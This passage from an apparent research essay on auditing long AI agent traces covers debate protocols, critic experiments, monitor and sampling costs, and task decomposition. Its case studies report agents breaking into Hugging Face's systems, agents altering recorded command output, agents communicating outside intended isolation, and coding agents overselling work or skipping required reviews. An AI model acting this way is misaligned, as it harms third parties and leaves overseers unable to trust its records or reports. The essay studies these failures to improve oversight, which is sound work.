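An estimator could try to defeat sound arguments too, by casting a little doubt on every subclaim. The protocol therefore works only for arguments that can withstand small doubts. Suppose the true answers to a node's subclaims each change with a probability of at most ε. The node is ρ-stable if its own answer then changes with a probability of at most ρ × ε. (A revision of July 2026 corrected an error in the main theorem that came from an earlier definition of stability.)

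Suppose two thirds of studies find that a drug works, and the claim is that a majority do. Overturning the claim would take serious flaws in a quarter of the favourable studies, which is a sixth of all studies, so ρ is 4 however many studies there are. A weakest-link node with five true subclaims has a ρ of 5, the worst possible value, because changing any one of them changes the answer.

Stability determines how many debates it takes to get a useful training signal. If each claim splits into q subclaims over d levels, and debaters can only guess where the fault is, exposing it takes about qᵈ debates. Prover-estimator debate takes about ρᵈ. The table applies these estimates to nodes with five true subclaims, ignoring constant factors.

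| What the node's answer requires | ρ | Debates, 3 levels | Debates, 6 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five subclaims | 5 | 125 | 15,625 |
| A majority of the five | 5/3 | about 5 | about 21 |

For a weakest-link task, the protocol is therefore no better than guessing. The main theorem has two parts. If an honest prover knows the answers to all its subclaims and its argument is stable, its average score is at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹. Any prover's average score over many questions is at most

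(share of questions it answers correctly) ÷ ρᵈ⁺¹ + η,

provided the estimator uses enough computing power to make η small. The second part doesn't require stability, so an unstable argument may fail even when it is right, but obfuscation doesn't help a wrong one.

The computation the estimator needs grows with 2 to the power of 3q, where q is the number of subclaims under each node. That factor is about 33,000 for five subclaims and over a billion for ten, so each node can have only a few children. The proof shows that a good estimator of limited size exists, but the procedure for constructing it requires the true answers, so developers would have to hope that training finds such an estimator.

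The protocol also gives no guarantee about any single answer, because the scores favour the truth only on average. It therefore suits training better than deciding whether to act on one transit recommendation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues do not solve the problems of systematic human error or of information that debaters might hide in their subclaims. For arguments that depend on every step, they suggest checking the mathematical parts with a proof assistant such as Lean and using debate only for claims based on uncertain evidence. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) continues the theoretical work on stability.

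### Experiments with critics and debates

Recent experiments mostly test whether a critic helps with a single answer, not whether it can guide someone through a large tree. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a stronger model solved a problem and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In one condition, only the solver argued for its answer. In the other, a critic as strong as the solver could agree or disagree.

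The experiments used 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. The judge could see the whole problem and the proposed answer. The last column gives the change in macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for correct and incorrect answers.

| Task | Solver and critic | Judge | Change with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 points |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 points, not significant |
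| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 points, not significant |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 points |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | +15.7 points |

In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. For example, the judge could work through an input that the critic predicted would make the program fail. Judges in these pairings accepted wrong answers 7.3 to 10 percentage points less often. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did much less checking once it had the critic's opinion.

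A single critique gave most of the benefit, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so an overseer could probably use one critique and skip the debate. With only five pairings, it is hard to separate the effect of the critic's advantage from that of the models' general ability. The tasks also have answers that a program can verify, unlike the transit question.

Elasky and colleagues also describe older experiments that are closer to the problem of overseeing a long trace. A judge answered questions about a passage that only the debaters could see. The judge did better with debate than with advice from one model, but the advantage shrank when the judge could read the passage too. Some of the benefit therefore seems to come from having help finding the relevant lines, which an overseer with a 45,000-word trace also needs.

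Evidence from human judges is also encouraging. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged factual claims about COVID-19. Their accuracy rose by 6.9% after a debate between two models and fell by 1.3% after hearing from one model. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) compared people with weaker models as judges of debates about 10 scientific and technological discoveries. Before the researchers adjusted for the judges' prior beliefs, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the fall was not statistically significant. An overseer should therefore test a model as a judge before giving it the final judgement.

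### What the critic has to contribute

The overseer's six minutes are enough only if the critic has already done most of the audit. The chance of catching a fault is roughly

(chance that the critic disputes the answer) × (chance that it leads to the right node) × (chance that the overseer recognises the fault).

If a critic goes down the tree one level at a time and picks the right child 90% of the time, it reaches the right node in 73% of three-level trees and 53% of six-level ones. If the other two chances are also 90%, the audit catches 59% of faults in three-level trees and 43% in six-level ones. A critic that checks every node first and then traces a path up from the fault avoids these accumulating errors, but it has to process the whole tree.

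For the transit tree, one such pass costs about $1.56 at the earlier prices, the same as having a monitor check every node. A guided descent can therefore be combined with machine checking, and it can be used to present the result to a person. In the theorems, too, human effort stays low because the debaters do the work. In the second version of doubly-efficient debate, each debater may have to simulate many judgements at every step, for a total on the order of K² × T log T.

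The critic also needs a reason to look for faults. In a debate, it gains whatever its opponent loses, so training should make it look for them. But *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) shows that errors in the judge's verdicts can disproportionately harm learning through debate, and that competition between models can work less well than cooperation. If overseers often reject valid objections they can't follow, the critic may learn to raise only the obvious ones.

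If the critic raises no objection, that is evidence of a sound answer only to the extent that the critic finds faults when they exist. The overseer can measure how often it does so in the same ways as a monitor's recall. Using a different model as the critic may also help, because a copy of the original model might share its mistakes and find nothing to dispute. The overseer would then approve the busway without having read any nodes.

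## How the costs grow as tasks get longer

Three more rounds of five-way splits would grow the transit tree from 156 nodes to 781, then 3,906, then 19,531. A trace that grew at the same pace would go from 60,000 tokens to 300,000, then 1.5 million, then 7.5 million. Agents already produce records of this size. The record of the machine learning project that Pilditch and colleagues laid out on a timeline ran to 13 million tokens.

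The table applies the earlier methods to all four sizes. As before, it assumes a reading speed of 238 words a minute, 500 tokens per node, and prices of $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written. Times are for a person reading, and dollar amounts are the cost of running a model.

| Method | 156 nodes or 60,000 tokens | 781 nodes or 300,000 tokens | 3,906 nodes or 1.5 million tokens | 19,531 nodes or 7.5 million tokens |
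|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person reads the whole trace | 3.2 hours | 16 hours | 79 hours | 394 hours |
| Person reads the whole tree | 4.1 hours | 21 hours | 103 hours | 513 hours |
| Random nodes, 5% faulty | 59 nodes, 1.5 hours | 59 nodes, 1.5 hours | 59 nodes, 1.5 hours | 59 nodes, 1.5 hours |
| Random nodes, one faulty | 149 nodes, 3.9 hours | 742 nodes, 19 hours | 3,711 nodes, 97 hours | 18,555 nodes, 487 hours |
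| Guided descent | 4 nodes, 6 minutes | 5 nodes, 8 minutes | 6 nodes, 9 minutes | 7 nodes, 11 minutes |
| Monitor reads the trace once | $0.15 | $0.63 | $3.03 | $15 |
| Monitor reads 5,000-token chunks | $0.29 | $1.43 | $7.13 | $36 |
| Monitor rereads the trace every 6,000 tokens | $0.66 | $15 | $377 | $9,383 |
| Monitor checks every node | $1.56 | $7.81 | $39 | $195 |

At the largest size, reading the trace once takes about ten working weeks, again not counting any time for checking. The sampling rows are based on a 95% chance of finding a fault, assuming the overseer recognises every fault they read.

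### How many faults there are

The two sampling rows differ only in the number of faulty nodes. If a sample of 59 nodes contains no faults, it supports the same 5% limit on the share of faulty nodes at every tree size. But 5% is about 8 nodes in the smallest tree and 977 in the largest, so the same hour and a half of reading could leave far more faults undetected in the largest tree.

For a weakest-link task, making the system more reliable moves its trees from the row where sampling is quick to the row where it is slow. With a 1% fault rate per node and independent faults, 21% of 156-node trees are entirely sound, but only 0.04% of 781-node trees are. An overseer of a 781-node tree can assume that the answer is wrong without sampling, and has about eight faults to find and repair. For 95% of the largest trees to be sound, the fault rate has to be about 0.00026%. An unsound tree will then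 nearly always contain a single fault, which takes 487 hours to find by random sampling in the largest tree.

A task that can tolerate scattered faults, such as an average of thousands of rough estimates, stays in the 59-node row at any length.

### What the monitor rows leave out

The dollar amounts are small in most of the monitor rows, but they exclude the time people spend on false alarms. Suppose a monitor checks every node and wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones, and a person needs 20 minutes to investigate each flag.

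| | 156 nodes | 781 nodes | 3,906 nodes | 19,531 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms | 8 | 39 | 195 | 977 |
| Time to investigate them | 2.6 hours | 13 hours | 65 hours | 326 hours |

For the largest tree, this takes almost as long as reading the equivalent trace. To keep the work at 2.6 hours, the false alarm rate would have to fall to 0.04% per node. A second monitor could recheck only the flagged nodes for about $10. If its mistakes were independent of the first monitor's, it would cut the 977 false alarms to 49, leaving 16 hours of work. But if each monitor has 90% recall, the two together would catch only 81% of faults.

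False alarms also add up across chunks. The longest trace has 1,875 chunks, so a monitor that wrongly flags 1% of sound chunks would raise about 19 false alarms on it even if every chunk were sound.

The row for a single reading also assumes that the monitor can fit the whole trace in its context window and reads every part equally well. A million-token window is too small for either of the two longest traces. Even when a trace fits, recall may fall, as it did in the Anthropic Fellows experiment with 800,000 tokens of harmless activity. Rereading the trace as it grows helps recall, but the cost rises roughly with the square of the length, because a longer trace needs more checks and each check covers more text.

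Guided descent adds only one node for each round of splitting. The 11 minutes in the last column don't include the critic's work, which would cost $195 if the critic had to check every node. The 11 minutes are also enough only if the critic picks the right child at every level, which is less likely in a deeper tree.

The short path also depends on the tree's shape. If 19,531 steps form a chain in which each step builds on the last, a dispute that moves back one step at a time could pass through all of them. To avoid that, the critic would have to name the faulty step directly or search for it by repeatedly halving the chain, which takes 15 rounds.

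### What it costs to produce a tree

A developer also has to pay for the tree. If each worker (the model call that produces one node) reads the 2,000-token brief and writes 500 tokens, a node costs 0.9 cents, so the smallest tree costs $1.40 and the largest $176. The matching traces cost $0.60 and $75 to write. The tree is a little over twice as expensive at every size, mostly because every worker reads its own copy of the brief. At the largest size the difference is about $100, which is very little if the tree saves even a few days of an expert's reading.

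When the task requires tools, the tree may be cheaper than a single agent. If a single agent calls a tool every 6,000 tokens and rereads its whole history each time, it reads as much as the monitor in the table's rereading row. That costs 66 cents for the shortest trace and over $9,000 for the longest. Discounts for repeated text and summaries of old history lower this cost, but a worker in a tree doesn't carry that history at all.

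Coordination can cancel that saving. Workers could recover some of the missing context by telling one another what they had found. If every worker sent every other worker a 100-token note, the workers in the smallest tree would read 2.4 million tokens of notes, at a cost of about $5, and those in the largest tree would read 38 billion, at about $76,000. Allowing messages only between a node and its parent is much cheaper, but then the worker who prices the tram tracks won't hear that another worker has found water mains under the street.

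The evidence is mixed on whether splitting a task reduces a model's ability. Radhakrishnan and colleagues found that answering subquestions separately lowered accuracy on short multiple-choice questions by 4.2 points compared with a chain of thought. Splitting can help on longer work with tools. *TaReD* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that splits a task recursively and looks up the tools for each part only when it needs them. On complex interactive tasks, the system's success rate was up to 40 percentage points higher than those of the other methods tested, which included a single chain of reasoning and actions and used the same models and budgets.

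"Up to" refers to the largest gain. One of the other methods also split tasks recursively, so the splitting can't account for all of the improvement. The system also reduces the context workers have to share, because a subtask that needs another's result gets a reference to that value instead of the other subtask's full history. Where possible, the system also stores the value's source, so an auditor could trace it.

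### A task with a million steps

The most extreme test of decomposition so far used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) gave each move to a separate call of a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, and completed the puzzle without a mistake. In earlier tests by other researchers, reasoning models working alone usually managed five or six disks, or at most 63 moves, before their success rate fell to zero.

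Each call received the overall strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. It returned the next move and the resulting position, which the system passed to the next call. For every move, the system collected answers until one was ahead of all the others by k votes. If a single answer is right with probability p, and all wrong answers agree with each other (the worst case), the right answer wins with probability

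1 ÷ (1 + ((1 − p) ÷ p)ᵏ).

The chance that all s moves are right is this number raised to the power s. With p at 99.9%, a lead of two votes gives about a 35% chance of completing the million moves without error, and a lead of three, which Meyerson and colleagues used, gives 99.9%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of s, so total cost grows in proportion to s × ln s. For the transit trees, if each node has a 1% error rate and the target is for 95% of trees to be fully sound, a lead of two votes is enough at 156 nodes and a lead of three is enough at the other sizes.

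Voting becomes much more expensive when each call has to produce more moves. With 10,000 moves per call, the cost would be about 22,000 times as high under the paper's formula, because two answers that long would almost never match. The formula assumes that a model can't notice and fix its own mistakes, which reasoning models often do, so it probably overstates the advantage of tiny steps over a long trace.

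Splitting the task also let the researchers use a cheap model. They estimated that the more expensive reasoning models would have cost more in total even with no errors and no voting.

*On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026), a theoretical paper, presents the result as an example of how checking each step keeps errors from accumulating with depth. It describes the system's resemblance to its own model as structural, because its theorems concern deterministic checks and the system used random samples.

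The result is good evidence about carrying out a known plan, but much weaker evidence about work like the transit comparison. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy and decided in advance what counted as a step, and they treat finding good decompositions automatically as a separate, open problem. The next worker in their task also needs to know only the positions of the 20 disks, whereas deciding what the next worker needs to know is a large part of the transit work. Voting is also less useful in the transit case, because sound estimates often don't match.

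The resulting record would be unusually easy to audit because every step contains the position before and after the move, so a program could check each one against the rules. Someone who doubted the final position could also find the first error by halving the chain about 20 times, without asking the model to write anything new.

Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. The system discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted, which reduced the number of steps where the first two votes were both wrong. Most steps were settled within a few rounds, but one took 18. If the overseer could check only a few nodes by hand, the close votes and long answers in the record would be a sensible place to start.

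### Auditing 1,300 transcripts in six days

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while working on cybersecurity tests. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research examined what the agents had done. The three spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full reasoning, along with over 70,000 messages and files from a board the agents had used to communicate.

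Many of the transcripts were several million tokens long. Even if each were only one million tokens, a person would need about 68,000 hours, or 34 years of full-time work, to read them all once. Models therefore did most of the reading. METR used agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents often managed large trees of sub-agents, so the audit itself was a tree of subtasks. The audit cost about $400,000 in API credits, or roughly $300 per transcript. OpenAI raised METR's limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million.

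The main method was a sweep, in which the model read every transcript one context window at a time and looked for a particular kind of behaviour. For each window, it listed the most relevant entries, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Another agent then read the highest-rated examples and a random selection, went back to some of the transcripts, and wrote a report. METR ran 12 sweeps over the full set. The three researchers also read many messages and parts of transcripts themselves, including some chosen at random.

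The analysis agents produced over a thousand pages. At 500 words a page, one person would need about 35 hours to read them, before checking anything against the transcripts. METR did not have time to read and use much of the output from several sweeps, and says it had to rely substantially on the agents' judgement.

That judgement was often poor. One agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart, which METR noticed only after some time, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. METR also found that the model tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, so its summaries could make bad conduct look more innocent than it was. About 5% of the agents under investigation were themselves running on GPT-5.6 Sol, and METR could not rule out that the model had misled it. METR believes that a human researcher with enough time would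 have avoided most of the errors, but that people could not have done the same investigation in the time available without AI.

The sweeps could miss things that their instructions didn't specifically mention. An early sweep for deception missed that some agents had altered the recorded results of their own commands. When METR ran a sweep for such alterations, it found clear cases in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, but still missed at least one case that METR knew about. All the alterations METR found were small and obvious tests, but it could not rule out subtler ones. Even a careful reader or a good monitor is not enough if the system under audit can change its own record.

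Random sampling was most useful for checking whether the evidence was complete. OpenAI had selected about 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR drew 100 random messages from the board and tried to find the agent that had written each one. Of the 15 messages about the intrusion, it could trace only three to a transcript in the set. OpenAI repeated the test with a larger sample and estimated that the set contained about 30% of the relevant activity. It then supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts, some of which were already in the first set.

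METR repeated the test on the combined set and found the exact action behind 93 of the 100 messages and the likely agent behind another six. It concluded that the agents in its dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity. With one message in 100 left untraced, the sample rules out a missing share above about 4.7% with 95% confidence, so it supports "over 95%" better than "well over 95%". The transcripts also had gaps, and METR estimated that they covered a little over 90% of what happened on the board.

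A hundred messages were enough to show that the first dataset was missing most of the relevant activity. Reading only that dataset, however carefully, would not have revealed this.

METR took no payment from OpenAI, but it accepted free credits and let the company redact non-public information. The investigation covered only what the agents did, why they did it, and how they worked together. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR acknowledges that a full investigation that included the causes in training could take weeks or months.

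### When separate workers communicate

OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them exchanged messages through a shared internal service. Such communication undermines sampling, voting and local checks, which all rely on agents being separate.

Sampling becomes less informative because the agents' faults no longer occur independently. Of 30 agent runs that METR picked at random, nine had received assignments directly or indirectly from a single coordinating agent. If such influence creates a correlation of 0.1 between agents, then by the formula for grouped faults, 1,200 agents provide only about as much information as ten independent ones about how often the system misbehaves. METR didn't measure this correlation, and it could be much higher, since over 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for some hours before the intrusion took part in it.

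Some agents given the same task also found each other and formed teams. In a voting scheme, these agents would have been the independent voters, but once they have shared their notes, their agreement may only show that they read the same message.

Local checks become harder because a transcript no longer contains everything needed to understand it. METR found that messages and pieces of reasoning were difficult to interpret without extensive context. To recover that context, it had a model identify the most important messages that agents wrote and read in each context window, then matched writers with readers. This method produced about 110,000 apparently distinct messages, more than the message board contained, partly because it counted messages that agents had tried but failed to post.

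The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions, so METR estimated them from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. When METR hid known times to test the method, half the estimates were within about 12 seconds, but the worst was off by around nine hours.

A tree transcript would have stored these links from the start, provided that workers could communicate only through the tree. A tree of 1,200 nodes has 1,199 parent-child links. If any worker can write to any other, 719,400 pairs could have communicated, and the auditor has to find out which ones did.

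Before relying on a sample of nodes, an overseer needs evidence that the workers were separate. Log files from shared services could provide some. The overseer could also give a few workers distinctive but harmless facts and check whether those facts turn up in nodes that should not have them. Finding none would make widespread sharing less likely, though the test could miss a channel that only a few workers use. If workers do communicate, every message has to be recorded as an input to the node that received it. For METR's agents, that would have meant about 58 messages and files per agent on average, and more where several agents read the same item.

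### Auditing ordinary coding sessions

The Hugging Face incident was unusually large, so it may be a poor guide to everyday audits. For *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, the research organisation Transluce used models to check 8,600 coding sessions. Some came from its own staff and the rest from *SWE-chat*, a public dataset of sessions by open-source developers. *SWE-chat* sessions average about 59 tool calls, so most are probably far shorter than METR's transcripts.

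The audit looked for two kinds of misconduct. One was overselling, where an agent describes its work as more complete or better tested than the transcript supports. The other was weakening or skipping a required review of the agent's work without the user's permission.

Transluce wrote detailed instructions for each kind, including a procedure, worked examples and a definition of severe cases. Opus 5 then judged every transcript. Whenever it called a case severe, GPT-5.6 Sol had to argue as strongly as possible that nothing was wrong, then decide whether to overturn the verdict. People reviewed disagreements between the two models and revised the instructions.

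| | Public sessions, all cases | Public sessions, severe cases | Transluce's sessions, all cases | Transluce's sessions, severe cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overselling | 34.7% | 1.8% | 5.7% | 0.1% |
| Weakened or skipped review | 14.7% | 1.9% | 0.7% | 0.0% |

The procedure mainly checks for false alarms among severe cases, since the second model looks only at sessions that the first has flagged. Transluce doesn't report how many severe cases the judge missed. Even if people read 300 random unflagged sessions and found no severe cases, the judge could still have missed about 50 among some 5,000 public sessions, compared with the roughly 90 of each kind that it found.

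Omissions were hard to confirm here too. To show that an agent had claimed a change was ready without running a required review, the judge had to check the whole transcript for that review. Transluce decided not to measure laziness for similar reasons. Splitting the transcript into chunks doesn't help unless something keeps track of which required steps the agent has taken. Confirming an omission therefore takes more reading as the session gets longer, while a false statement may be apparent from one claim and one test result.

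The transcripts also didn't include the full codebase, so Transluce often couldn't tell how serious a skipped test was. It counted a case as severe only if the transcript alone could prove the misconduct, which is another reason the reported rates may be too low.

One user accounted for almost half of the severe cases of weakened review, possibly because that user's projects had unusually explicit review rules for agents to break. The rate in a random sample of sessions could therefore vary considerably depending on how many came from that user. Taking a few sessions from each of many users would give a more reliable estimate, as would taking a few nodes from each of many trees.

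### Monitoring a run as it grows

An audit after the fact can't stop an agent while it is working. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor for a model that may work for days. OpenAI had let some staff use the model, but paused access after it acted in ways existing tests had not revealed. OpenAI concluded that approving or blocking individual actions was no longer enough, because a series of actions could lead to something nobody would have approved, even if each one looked acceptable.

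The new monitor follows the whole run as it develops. If it detects signs that the model is ignoring a user's instruction or a safety limit, it can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. This leaves the decision to someone who knows the task, but every false alarm stops the work. A 7.5-million-token run with a check every 6,000 tokens would have 1,250 checks. At a false alarm rate of 0.1% per check, the monitor would interrupt a run with no violations 1.25 times on average, and at 1% it would do so 12.5 times. OpenAI says its first version was deliberately cautious and that it has since reduced unnecessary interruptions, but it gives no rates.

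To test the monitor, OpenAI reran a small set of situations in which the model had previously misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity. This result is hard to compare with other monitors without recall figures. The model didn't always repeat its earlier behaviour in the reruns, and the test covered only kinds of failure OpenAI already knew about.

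OpenAI also found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long runs, until it trained them to do better. If that is typical, the fault rate rises as a trace gets longer, so a sample from the first part would underestimate the rate for the whole trace. But when Meyerson and colleagues gave each step its own short context, the error rate per step stayed about the same as the puzzle grew, so an estimate from a small puzzle remained useful for one with a million moves.
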